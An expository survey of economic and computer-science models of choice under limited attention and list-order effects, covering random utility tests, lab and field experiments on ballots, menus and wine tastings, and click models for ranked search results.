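Suppose a customer always prefers coffee to tea, and either drink to leaving with nothing. She notices coffee with probability 0.6 and, independently, tea with probability 0.5. When the café offers both, she orders coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and otherwise leaves.

Her friend notices everything on the menu, but her tastes change from day to day:

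| The friend's ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, leaving | 0.3 |
| Coffee, leaving, tea | 0.3 |
| Tea, leaving, coffee | 0.2 |
| Leaving, coffee, tea | 0.2 |

The friend also orders coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.2. If the café runs out of coffee, both women order tea with probability 0.5. If it runs out of tea, both order coffee with probability 0.6.

Manzini and Mariotti show that such a friend exists for every customer who follows their attention rule, however many options there are. The friend is "in the mood" for each option with the same probability that the customer notices it, and she ranks the options she is not in the mood for below leaving. The attention rule is therefore a random utility rule once leaving counts as an option.

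Suppose both women order tea and the waiter brings them coffee by mistake. The inattentive customer is pleased, because she would have ordered coffee if she had noticed it. Her friend is annoyed, because on days when she orders tea she would rather leave than drink coffee. The café's sales records don't include these reactions.

### What depends on the answer

A large sign advertising coffee would raise the inattentive customer's probability of ordering it from 0.6 to 1, and she would be better off by her own ranking. The sign would not affect her friend, who would order coffee more often only if the café improved it or lowered the price.

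The same problem arises when the data record choices at different prices rather than from different menus. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, studies shoppers whose consideration sets may be related to their tastes but don't respond to prices. He proves that if price differences stay within some limit, these shoppers can make the same choices as shoppers who consider everything. Someone who never considers a phone behaves like someone who dislikes it so much that no discount in the data would persuade her. If 70% of shoppers buy the phone when its price is lowest relative to every rival's, the proportion who consider it could be anything from 70% to 100%.

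For some purposes, we don't need to tell limited attention from changing tastes. Allen shows that both kinds of model make the same predictions about a price change and its effect on average welfare. But they make different predictions about a campaign that makes everyone consider the phone. If everyone already considers it, the campaign has no effect. If some people don't, the gain could be zero or arbitrarily large, because the data contain no information about how much those people would value the phone.

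### When attention and tastes both vary

A breach of regularity rules out a fixed lottery over tastes, but it doesn't prove that people overlooked anything, because people who randomise on purpose can also breach regularity. The inattentive customer in the café never breaches it, so the absence of a breach doesn't prove that people paid attention.

Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, let attention and tastes vary together. Each person has a ranking ≻ and a consideration set *D*, and the two may be related, for instance because people who love coffee are more likely to notice it. If *π* gives the proportion of people of each type on the menu *A*, then

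$$p(a,A)=\sum_{\succ}\sum_{D\subseteq A}\pi_A(\succ,D)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ is best in }D\text{ by }\succ]$$

They make two assumptions. The first is stability, which means that the distribution of rankings is the same on every menu. The second is that Cattaneo and colleagues' monotonic attention holds within each group of people who share a ranking, so adding an option to the menu never makes an existing consideration set more likely in that group.

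Neither assumption alone rules out any choice data. If we assume only stability, we can always suppose that people consider nothing except the option they choose, so their rankings never matter. If we assume only monotonic attention, we can suppose that everyone considers everything and that tastes change to suit the menu. Together, though, the assumptions rule out some behaviour. Here is Kashaev and Aguiar's example with drinks in place of letters:

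| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Always coffee |
| Coffee, juice | Always coffee |
| Tea, lemonade | Always tea |
| Coffee, tea, lemonade | Always tea |
| Coffee, juice, lemonade | Always juice |
| Tea, juice, lemonade | Sometimes lemonade |

1. Nobody chooses tea over coffee until lemonade joins the menu, and then everybody chooses tea. By monotonic attention, they can't be choosing it from consideration sets without lemonade, because those sets would have led some people to choose tea before. So everyone considers lemonade and prefers tea to it.
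2. By the same argument, everyone prefers juice to lemonade.
3. Anyone who chooses lemonade when tea and juice are also available must therefore have considered only lemonade. Some people would then also consider only lemonade, and choose it, when tea is the only alternative. But nobody does.

To test the model on real data, a researcher checks whether any proportions *π* satisfy all these conditions. The conditions are linear, so this is a standard computing problem, though a large one. With six options, the matrix of conditions has about 1.8 million rows and 4.4 million columns, and nearly all its entries are zero.

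When data pass the test, an analyst learns little about the balance between attention and tastes. If the data satisfy regularity, the analyst learns nothing about what people prefer, as in the original random attention model. If adding an option makes coffee more likely to be chosen, the analyst learns only that coffee can't be everyone's least favourite.

A slightly stronger assumption about attention can make it possible to recover many more preferences from choice data. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) found that a standard model of limited attention revealed no preferences for 63% of their experimental subjects. They then assumed that people compare at least two options before choosing, which rules out the possibility that people consider only the option they choose. This model described the choices almost as well and revealed some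 preferences for every subject. Overall, it recovered a third of the preferences that full attention would have revealed.

### Whose price changed?

*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses prices to detect inattention. If shoppers consider every phone, a small rise in the price of phone A increases sales of phone B by as much as the same rise in the price of B increases sales of A. This is because both changes affect the shoppers who are almost indifferent between A and B. The two effects can differ if a price change also affects which phones people consider.

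Suppose people have an insurance plan that renews automatically. Each year 20% of them compare plans, and half of those switch, so 10% switch overall. If every rival plan becomes $100 cheaper, 60% of those who compare plans switch. But the other customers don't notice the lower prices, so only 12% switch overall.

Suppose instead that their own plan becomes $100 more expensive. The price difference is the same as before, so 60% of the customers who are paying attention switch. But the increase also makes more customers pay attention, say 30% instead of 20%, so 18% switch overall. With full attention, the two price changes would have had the same effect.

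The ratio of 18 to 12 shows that the increase raised attention by half, but not what the level of attention was. A rise from 40% to 60% could produce the same figures if awake customers were half as likely to switch. To find the level in this example, we would also need to know attention at some price, which we would if, for instance, a large enough increase woke everyone.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that such asymmetries can identify both attention and preferences in two common kinds of model. In one, people either keep their default or compare everything, as in the example. In the other, they notice each product independently, with a probability that depends on its own features. Researchers therefore don't need a variable that affects only attention. Earlier studies often used advertising as that variable, but it may also make people like a product more.

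This doesn't contradict Allen's result, because he assumes that prices don't affect attention, and the method works only if they do. Allen also points out that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume attention is independent of hidden differences in taste. The method could mislead if the people who care most about low premiums are also the ones who start considering other plans.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a laboratory where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. The researchers then estimated both availability and preferences from choices and prices alone. Their estimates were accurate, while standard models with a similar number of parameters got the effects of price changes wrong. This is good evidence that the calculations work, but products that an experimenter withholds are a simpler case than products that a shopper overlooks.

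They then studied Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people, where more than 90% of members stay in the same plan each year. Some economists have proposed a "smart default" that would move people to a cheaper plan unless they opted out. This could save members money if they stay because they aren't paying attention, but if they stay because changing plans is a burden, they will opt out and the policy will achieve nothing.

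Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a lot of inattention, but also substantial costs of getting used to a new plan. They estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but that moving only people who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

### Making the options harder to read

An experimenter can make options harder or easier to examine, or shuffle their order in a list, without changing the options themselves. In *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of examining options in a large online experiment. They rejected random utility but not Brady and Rehbeck's logit attention model.

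For their 2019 working paper, Aguiar, Boccardi and their co-authors recruited 2,135 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 12,297 choices. They used five lotteries, including one that paid 50 tokens or nothing with equal chances and one that paid 30 or 10. The experiment covered every possible menu of these lotteries, and participants could always take a default of 12 tokens for certain.

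To make the lotteries harder to consider, the experimenters wrote each prize as a string of additions and subtractions, with five numbers at high cost and three at medium cost. At low cost, each prize was a single number. The default was always a plain number and was already selected when the page opened. Each person saw either the full menu or two menus that split the five lotteries. They faced each menu at high, then medium, then low cost, and the instructions didn't mention that the lotteries stayed the same. Participants were paid for one randomly selected choice.

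The default became more popular as the arithmetic got harder, so the treatment had an effect. The table gives the p-values from the tests, where a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for rejecting a model:

| Model | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Random utility with expected-utility tastes | below 0.002 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
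| Logit attention | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Independent attention | 0.02 | – | 0.27 |
| Random categories | 0.02 | – | 0.42 |

In the last three models, people have different tastes but all maximise expected utility. Independent attention is Manzini and Mariotti's rule. Under random categories, a person draws a set of lotteries from a fixed list and considers those that are on the menu. Both models are special cases of random utility, so the medium-cost data are evidence against them too.

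At any single cost level, the evidence against random utility is weak. Even at medium cost, Aguiar and Boccardi could reject it only at the 10% level. Comparing cost levels gives the clearest result. Since the lotteries and payments stayed the same, the distribution of tastes should have stayed the same too. Aguiar and Boccardi rejected a stable distribution under random utility (p < 0.002) but not under logit attention (p = 0.66). Tastes alone could explain the whole experiment only if people's tastes for money changed with the length of the sums.

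Random utility and logit attention both fit the high-cost choices well, but they differ on why some people took the default. Under random utility, these people preferred it, whereas under logit attention they considered none of the lotteries. Assuming logit attention and a standard one-number measure of risk aversion, the researchers estimated that limited consideration kept 24% of people from their best option at high cost, 17% at medium cost and 4% at low cost. Under random utility, the figure would be zero at every cost level.

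The experiment is strong evidence against stable tastes with full attention, but weaker evidence for logit attention in particular. Logit attention has a separate weight for every possible consideration set, so it is flexible. Some people may also have considered the lotteries and decided that the sums weren't worth the trouble, or added them up wrongly. And because the costs always came in the same order, participants may have chosen differently at low cost partly because they had seen the lotteries before.

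### Watching people look

Records of search and eye movements seem to answer the question more directly. As evidence against full attention, Cattaneo and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Elena Reutskaja and co-authors that tracked eye movements as well as choices. Aguiar and Boccardi cite a 2012 study by Babur De los Santos and co-authors, who used web-browsing records to show that online shoppers consider relatively few websites.

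But looking at a product is not the same as considering it. A shopper may glance at a phone without taking it in, and she may ignore another because she already knows she dislikes the brand. The second case would look like inattention in the record, although the cause is her taste. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl therefore recommend treating gaze and search rank as predictors of whether someone considered an option, rather than as measurements of consideration.

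### New tests and their assumptions

Even a very simple form of inattention can look exactly like differences in taste. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that shoppers who share one preference, but consider only products below a personal price threshold, can make the same choices between two options as attentive shoppers with different tastes. Someone who never pays more than $500 for a phone may value it at $500, or value it at more but never look above that price.

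*Left-Digit Bias* (2026) separates limited attention from changing tastes by assuming that thresholds are whole numbers. Suppose a shopper values a notebook at $7 but considers only notebooks under $5. She buys it at $4.99 but not at $5.00. If many shoppers have this threshold, sales fall sharply with that one-cent rise. Differences in taste can't produce such a drop if people's valuations are spread smoothly around $5. The model allows any relationship between tastes and thresholds. However, shoppers who consider the notebook at both prices but read $4.99 as "four dollars and something" would also produce a sharp drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone failed to consider the notebook.

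*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) studies this question in WIC, a US food programme for low-income mothers and young children that many eligible families don't use. Its method allows hidden differences between households to affect both their attention and their choices, and it estimates attention by comparing sequences of decisions about whether to take part. However, it requires linear utility and records of individual households. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method needs only market shares and doesn't restrict the form of utility, but it can't allow for these hidden differences.

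In *Attention Overload* (2021), Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues assume that the probability of considering any option never rises as the menu grows. When the options appear in a list, their method can estimate both attention and the distribution of tastes. In a September 2026 version, they applied it to an experiment on travel modes that Wang and Zhu published in 2025. Their estimates of how many people preferred one mode to another closely matched the rankings that participants reported. The reported rankings are a useful check because people can rank a mode when asked, even if they overlooked it when they chose.

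## How does the order of a list affect what people choose?

People often choose differently when the same options appear in a different order. The position effect is the change in an option's choice probability caused only by its place in a list. The Luce rule and the attribute rule treat a menu as an unordered set, so they rule out this effect. Models of choice from lists take the order into account. In some, options near the top are more likely to be chosen, and in others, options near the bottom are. Experiments have found both patterns, as well as an advantage for options in the middle.

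### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) study people who pick one option from every list they encounter. The list may be physical, like a page of products, or mental, like the order in which lunch places come to mind.

One example is satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. A person with a fixed preference takes the first option that meets her threshold, or the last option on the list if none does. Suppose a shopper prefers phone *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, and *b* is just good enough. She takes *b* when the list runs *a*, *b*, *c*, and she takes *c* when it runs *c*, *b*, *a*.

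Rubinstein and Salant's main condition is partition independence. Write *D*(*L*) for the choice from list *L*, and ⟨*L*₁, *L*₂⟩ for the list *L*₁ followed by *L*₂. The condition is

$$D(\langle L_1,L_2\rangle)=D\big(D(L_1),D(L_2)\big)$$

A shopper ends up with the same phone whether she goes through the whole list or picks a favourite from each page and then compares the favourites if and only if she ranks the phones, possibly with ties, and breaks each tie by position. For some groups of tied phones she always takes the first on the list, and for others she always takes the last. A satisficer, who takes the first phone that is good enough, fits this description. She treats all the phones that are good enough as tied and takes the first of them. The rest are tied at a lower level, and if no phone is good enough she takes the last one.

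Order therefore matters little under partition independence. For example, someone who satisfies it would never take the middle one of three identical cans. Order matters more under other procedures. Suppose a shopper goes through a list of phones and takes the current one as soon as the next is worse. If she prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, she takes *b* from the list *b*, *a*, *c*, but she takes *c* if the shop removes *a*.

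Fixed rules like these look like random choice to an observer who can't see the order. A satisficer who finds two cameras good enough buys whichever one her search engine lists first. Rubinstein and Salant prove that such choices satisfy regularity, whatever the probabilities of the different orders, if and only if the person's rule satisfies partition independence. The shopper who stops at the first decline can violate regularity, because adding *a* between *b* and *c* makes her more likely to take *b*.

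### Searching to a random depth

A satisficer's stopping point depends on what she finds. In the model of Ishii, Kovach and Ülkü (2020), in *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists*, it is random. The person looks at the first *k* options and then chooses among those, so they form her consideration set. If *π*(*k*) is the probability of depth *k*, and *L*ₖ is the set of the first *k* options on the list *L*, she chooses *a* with probability

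$$p(a,L)=\sum_k \pi(k)\,\rho(a,L_k)$$

where *ρ*(*a*, *L*ₖ) is the probability that she chooses *a* from the options she has seen, or zero if she hasn't seen *a*.

Suppose the shopper looks at one phone with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and all three with probability 0.2, and always takes the best phone she has seen. She still prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. From the list *a*, *b*, *c* she takes *a* if she stops after one phone, *b* if she stops after two and *c* if she sees all three. From the list *c*, *b*, *a* she always takes *c*, because she sees it first and nothing beats it. The six possible orders give these probabilities:

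| List | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who sees only this table can infer the preference and the depths. Phone *c* must be the best, because she always takes it when it comes first. She takes *b* 30% of the time when it comes second after *a*, but never takes *a* when it comes second after *b*, so she prefers *b* to *a*. She takes *c* with probability 0.5 when it comes second and 0.2 when it comes third. She therefore sees all three phones with probability 0.2, exactly two with probability 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and only one with probability 0.5.

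Ishii and colleagues show that choices from lists also reveal both parts of the model when the second stage is random. One way to recover them works if she sometimes reaches the end of the list. Suppose she chooses among the phones she has seen by the Luce rule, with values of 2 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 5 for *c*:

1. She can choose the last phone on a list only if she sees all three. When *a*, *b* and *c* take turns in last place, their probabilities there are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10.
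2. These add up to 0.2, the probability that she reaches the end. Dividing each by 0.2 gives her choice probabilities from the full set: 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.
3. Now keep *c* last and let *a* and *b* take turns in second place, where their probabilities are 0.16 and 0.24. Subtracting the 0.04 and 0.06 that come from full searches leaves 0.12 and 0.18. These add up to 0.3, the probability of depth two, and their ratio gives her odds between *a* and *b*.

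In this model, moving an option up the list never makes it less likely to be chosen. However far down the list the shopper looks, she either sees the same phones as before or sees the promoted phone when she would otherwise have missed it.

People don't always search from the top down, though. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal, with seven papers to choose from and time to read only three. The papers were numbered arbitrarily from 1 to 7. Of the students, 39% chose to read papers 1, 2 and 3, which fits the model, but 19% chose 1, 4 and 7, the first, middle and last. Only 14% included paper 5, while 34% included paper 7.

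Rubinstein and Salant point out that this could violate regularity. Suppose the fifth paper is the best of the seven. Few editors read it, so few choose it. If two more papers arrive, the fifth becomes the middle one of nine, and more editors may read and choose it. Nobody in the survey saw nine papers, so this is a conjecture.

### Weights for positions

Tserenjigmid (2016), in *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory*, builds the effect of order into the Luce rule itself. Let *R*(*a*, *A*) be the position of *a* among the options on the menu *A*, counting from the top. Under the order-dependent Luce model, the value of an option depends on its position:

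$$p(a,A)=\frac{u\big(a,R(a,A)\big)}{\sum_{b\in A}u\big(b,R(b,A)\big)}$$

In a simple version, *u* is the option's ordinary Luce value times a weight for its position. Suppose phones *a*, *b* and *c* have values 2, 3 and 5, and the first, second and third positions have weights 3, 2 and 1. In the list *c*, *b*, *a*, the adjusted values are 15 for *c*, 6 for *b* and 2 for *a*, so the probability of choosing *c* is 15/23, or about 0.65. If the shop reverses the list and the weights stay the same, that probability falls to 5/17, or about 0.29.

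The odds between two options stay constant as long as neither changes position. On the list *c*, *b*, *a*, the odds of *c* against *b* are 15:6 whether or not *a* is available. But if the shop removes *b*, phone *a* moves up to second place and its adjusted value doubles, so the odds of *c* against *a* fall from 15:2 to 15:4. An analyst who doesn't know the order can often work it out from such changes. If removing an option doesn't change the odds between two others, the removed option probably comes after both.

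Tserenjigmid's model requires data in which the order of the list stays fixed and the available options vary, whereas the model of Ishii and colleagues requires data on the same options in different orders.

The weights don't have to fall from top to bottom. If second place has the largest weight, adding a weak phone at the top of the list can push another phone into second place and make it more likely to be chosen. The model can therefore violate regularity. This flexibility makes the model good for describing position effects, but it doesn't explain why one position has more weight than another.

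### Forgetting the start of the list

Yegane (2022), in *Stochastic Choice with Limited Memory*, describes someone who sees every option but may forget the earlier ones. Each new option interferes with her memory of those before it. She remembers option *a* through each interruption with probability *q*(*a*), and at the end she takes the best option she can recall. If *n*(*a*, *A*) options on the menu come after *a*, then

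$$p(a,A)=q(a)^{n(a,A)}\prod_{b\succ a}\Big(1-q(b)^{n(b,A)}\Big)$$

where the product covers the options on the menu that she prefers to *a*. She always remembers the last option, since nothing comes after it.

Let *q* be 0.5 for every phone. From the list *c*, *b*, *a*, she takes *c* only if she remembers it through two interruptions, which has probability 0.25. She takes *b* if she remembers it but has forgotten *c*, with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and otherwise she takes *a*. From the list *a*, *b*, *c* she always takes *c*. Reversing the list has the opposite effect to the one it has under random search depth:

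| Model | List *a*, *b*, *c*: probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c* | List *c*, *b*, *a*: probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, *b* good enough | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Random search depth | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Order-dependent Luce | 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.09, 0.26, 0.65 |
| Forgetting | 0, 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |

Forgetting can also violate regularity. Suppose that at each interruption the shopper remembers *c* with probability 0.5 and *b* with probability 0.9. If she sees only *c* and then *b*, she takes *b* half the time. Adding the poor phone *a* at the end gives her another chance to forget *c*, and the probability that she takes *b* rises to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.

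Yegane proves that if every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu, the list must run from best to worst. Otherwise some pair would have the better option last, and the person would always remember it and take it, so the worse option would never be chosen. Under this assumption, choices reveal the preference, the list and the memory probabilities, except for the order of the two least preferred options. Requiring a best-to-worst order severely restricts a model of lists, since few shops know each customer's ranking and arrange their products by it.

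Forgetting seems an odd explanation when all the products are in view. Yegane replies that shoppers barely look at them, citing a 1984 study in which 72% of consumers looked at only one item before deciding and 11% looked at more than two. But these figures support the model of Ishii and colleagues better than one in which people see everything and then forget it, because someone who looks at only one item has stopped searching.

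### Ballots, shelves and exams

*Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* (Bar-Hillel, 2015) reviews studies whose findings seem to contradict each other. People favour the first name on a ballot, the middle options on a supermarket shelf and in a multiple-choice test, and the items at both ends of a restaurant menu.

The ballot results fit satisficing and random search depth. Tserenjigmid cites a 2013 study by Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant, which estimated that candidates listed first in California city council and school board elections win 4–5% more often than they would without order effects. In primaries and non-partisan elections for state or federal office, being listed first adds about two percentage points to a candidate's vote. Inattention by a few voters is enough to produce a two-point gain. If two candidates are equally popular and 4% of voters read only the first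 name and choose it, the first candidate gets 52% of the vote.

If shoppers look through a shelf from one end to the other, neither search depth nor forgetting predicts an advantage for products in the middle. Moving a product towards the start never hurts it in the search-depth model, and moving it towards the end never hurts it in the forgetting model. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Bar-Hillel argues that the middle of a shelf gets more visual attention and is easier to reach. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma disagree in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*. They cite evidence that the preference depends on whether the items are pleasant or unpleasant, and think it more plausible that people follow a rule of thumb that the best items are in the middle.

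Shoppers may instead look back and forth. In Valkanova's *Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024), a person compares her current option with a competitor, may switch to it, and takes whichever option she is considering when she stops. Suppose she looks along a row of three identical cans and always moves to a neighbouring one. From either end she can only move to the middle, so she spends half her time there and a quarter at each end. If she stops after a large, random number of moves, she takes the middle can half the time.

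Position effects in multiple-choice exams have a different cause. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that in single questions both test makers and test takers prefer middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Bar-Hillel compares this to hide-and-seek, because the first and last positions seem too obvious for hiding the answer. The models of lists above don't describe this situation, because the test taker is trying to guess where someone else put the answer. Makers of real tests deliberately balance the positions of the correct answers, which removes most of their bias.

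### Restaurant menus

In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) tested whether a dish's position on a menu affects how often people order it. They gave each of 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu, with the same dishes in different orders, and asked them to choose an appetiser, a main course, a soft drink and a dessert. One student would win the meal they had chosen. The researchers compared the same dishes in different positions and found that 56% of orders came when the dish was at or near an end of its category, and 44% when it was nearer the middle.

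The researchers then alternated two menus in a Tel Aviv café for 30 days and recorded 951 orders. Dishes received 55% of their orders when they were near an end of the list. A split of this size means that a dish gets roughly a quarter more orders near an end than near the middle. The waiters who recorded the orders knew which menu was in use, but not what the researchers were looking for.

In the student experiment, the top half of each category got 50.5% of the orders and the bottom half got 49.5%. A model in which everyone searches from the top can't produce such an even split. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) allows shoppers to start from either side of a shelf, and the same idea would work for menus. Suppose there are three equally good dishes, half the diners read from the top and half from the bottom, and the search depths are the same as in the phone example. The dishes at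 the ends then get 39% of the orders each and the middle one gets 22%. The gap between the end and middle dishes was smaller in the experiment, so diners would have to read further than in this example.

It is hard to believe that half of all diners read menus from the bottom up. Bar-Hillel's later explanation is that people remember the first and last items best because they read a menu item by item. This would need a different theory of memory from Yegane's, which gives later items the advantage. Dayan and Bar-Hillel had themselves raised another objection, that diners can look at the menu again.

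### Tasting the same wine five times

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste two, three, four or five local wines and then name their favourite. Each person actually tasted the same wine every time, so the samples did not differ in quality.

When people tasted two wines, they preferred the first about 70% of the time. In every longer sequence, they chose the first more often than the second or third. Choices differed significantly from an even split in each of the four groups. People who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour the last of four or five, but this is less certain because only 40 of them tasted sequences that long.

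Search depth doesn't easily explain the advantage of the first wine, because everyone tasted all the wines before choosing. Forgetting predicts the opposite. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest instead that people compare each new wine with their current favourite, which wins 70% of the time. This is a random version of a procedure that Rubinstein and Salant call successive choice, in which a person keeps one option in mind and replaces it only if a new one is sufficiently better. It gives these probabilities:

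| Wines tasted | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | – |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The first wine has an advantage because it starts as the favourite, but it has to win every later comparison, while the last wine has to win only one. Mantonakis and colleagues report that the model fits almost perfectly when they let the favourite's advantage grow for wines that win later in the sequence. It still wrongly predicts that knowledgeable tasters will slightly favour the last of three wines. The less knowledgeable tasters favoured the first wine but not the last, perhaps because they made fewer of the later comparisons.

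The order-dependent Luce model can produce exactly the same table, with weights of 1, 0.43, 0.61, 0.87 and 1.25 for the five positions. A test with wines of different quality could distinguish the two explanations. Under the Luce model, adding a wine at the end doesn't change the odds of choosing one earlier wine over another. If people compare each wine with their current favourite, the new wine should beat a poor favourite more often than a good one, so the odds would shift towards the better of the earlier wines.

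## How are clicks and purchases in ranked results modelled?

Search engines and online shops use clicks to learn what people like. But people click only on results they have looked at, and they look more at the top of a list, so a result can get clicks because it is good or because it is near the top. Computer scientists try to separate the effects of quality and position with click models, which give the probability of a click on each result. Economists use models of costly search, which also cover purchases. Most of these models treat near-identical results as unrelated options, so they have the same problem with duplicates as the Luce rule.

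### Examination times appeal

In the position-based model, a user clicks on a result if she looks at its position and finds the result appealing. The examination probability *θ*ₖ is the chance that she looks at position *k*, and the appeal *r*(*a*) is the chance that she clicks on *a* once she has looked at it. The probability of a click on *a* in position *k* is

$$P(\text{click on }a\text{ at }k)=\theta_k\,r(a)$$

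Suppose every user looks at the first position and half of them look at the second. Result *a*, with appeal 0.2, comes first, and result *b*, with appeal 0.4, comes second. Each gets a click from 20% of users, since 1 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.4 both equal 0.2. Judged by clicks alone, the results would seem equally good. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who look at its position recovers the true appeals, 0.2 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*.

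The same correction works when a result has appeared in several positions. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, give the standard estimate, known as inverse-propensity scoring:

$$\hat r(a)=\frac{\sum_k M_k/\theta_k}{\sum_k N_k}$$

Here *N*ₖ is the number of times *a* appeared in position *k*, and *M*ₖ is the number of clicks it got there. If *b* appeared 500 times in each position, it would get about 200 clicks in the first and 100 in the second. Each click in the second position counts double, so the weighted total is 400 clicks over 1,000 appearances, or 0.4.

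The correction becomes unreliable far down the list. After 1,000 appearances in the first position, the standard error of *b*'s estimated appeal is about 0.015. After the same number of appearances in a position that only 2% of users look at, the standard error is about 0.14, because each click counts as 50.

Unlike a random choice rule, the position-based model lets a user click on several results or none, so the click probabilities on a page needn't add up to one. It also leaves out competition between results. If a much better result replaces *a* in the first position, the model predicts that *b* gets as many clicks as before.

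### Reading from the top

In the cascade model, results do compete. The user reads downwards, clicks on the first result that appeals to her, and leaves. She therefore clicks on *a* with probability

$$P(\text{click on }a)=r(a)\prod_{b\text{ above }a}\big(1-r(b)\big)$$

This is Manzini and Mariotti's formula for a person who overlooks some options, except that list order replaces preference order and an option's appeal replaces the chance of noticing it.

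Click rates from a single fixed list can't tell these models apart. Suppose 40% of users click on *a*, which comes first, and 30% click on *b*, which comes second. All three models can fit these figures, but they make different predictions about the reversed list:

| Model | Numbers that fit the original list | Reversed list: clicks on *a* | Reversed list: clicks on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Appeal 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* | 0.2 | 0.5 |
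| Manzini and Mariotti | Users prefer *a*, and notice *a* with probability 0.4 and *b* with 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Position-based | Examination 1 and 0.5, appeal 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for *b* | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under Manzini and Mariotti's model, the order makes no difference because users choose the better option wherever it appears. Under the cascade model, users choose *b* more often after the reversal because they no longer stop at *a* before reaching it.

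The simple cascade model cannot account for sessions with several clicks, because it allows only one. In logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu that Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, 47% of sessions had at least one click and 13% had at least two. Later versions of the model let users continue down the list if the result they clicked did not satisfy them.

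### Watching people search

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, and obtained usable recordings from 29 of them. On average, the students read the results from top to bottom and looked at far fewer of those they had to scroll down to see.

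The participants did not read the results in as strict an order as the cascade model assumes. In 57% of the cases where they clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second. They also looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more. Under the position-based model, this means the first result was more appealing.

To find out whether it was, the researchers secretly changed the order of Google's results for some students in a second round, which produced 16 usable recordings. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. The table covers the cases in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results, and the judges preferred one to the other:

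| Order of results | Judges preferred the first: clicks on the first | Judges preferred the second: clicks on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own order | 19 of 20 | 5 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 10 of 17 |

Students usually clicked on the first result even when the second looked better to the judges. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google's ranking. If they are right, an "examination probability" estimated from clicks measures trust in the ranking as well as whether people looked at the result. The counts are small and come from only 11 students, so the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

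A result's appeal also depended on the other results on the page. When the researchers reversed the list, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant. Joachims and colleagues therefore recommend using clicks only to compare results. If a user clicks on the third result but not the second, she probably prefers the third. In the first round, these comparisons matched the judges' assessments 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

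Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four explanations of position effects by changing the order of results on a major search engine. The cascade model best explained clicks near the top. Two other explanations fit the data poorly, namely that some users click on whatever comes first and that attention simply declines down the page.

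### When more clicks don't help

To correct clicks for examination, an analyst needs the examination probabilities, which the log does not contain. Suppose *a* always comes first, *b* always comes second, and each gets clicks from 20% of users. If everyone looks at the first position, *a* has appeal 0.2, but there are many possibilities for *b*:

| Examination probability of the second position | Appeal of *b* |
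|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |

No number of extra sessions with the same ranking would narrow this down. But if the search engine sometimes puts *b* first and 40% of users then click on it, the analyst knows that the second position gets half as much attention as the first.

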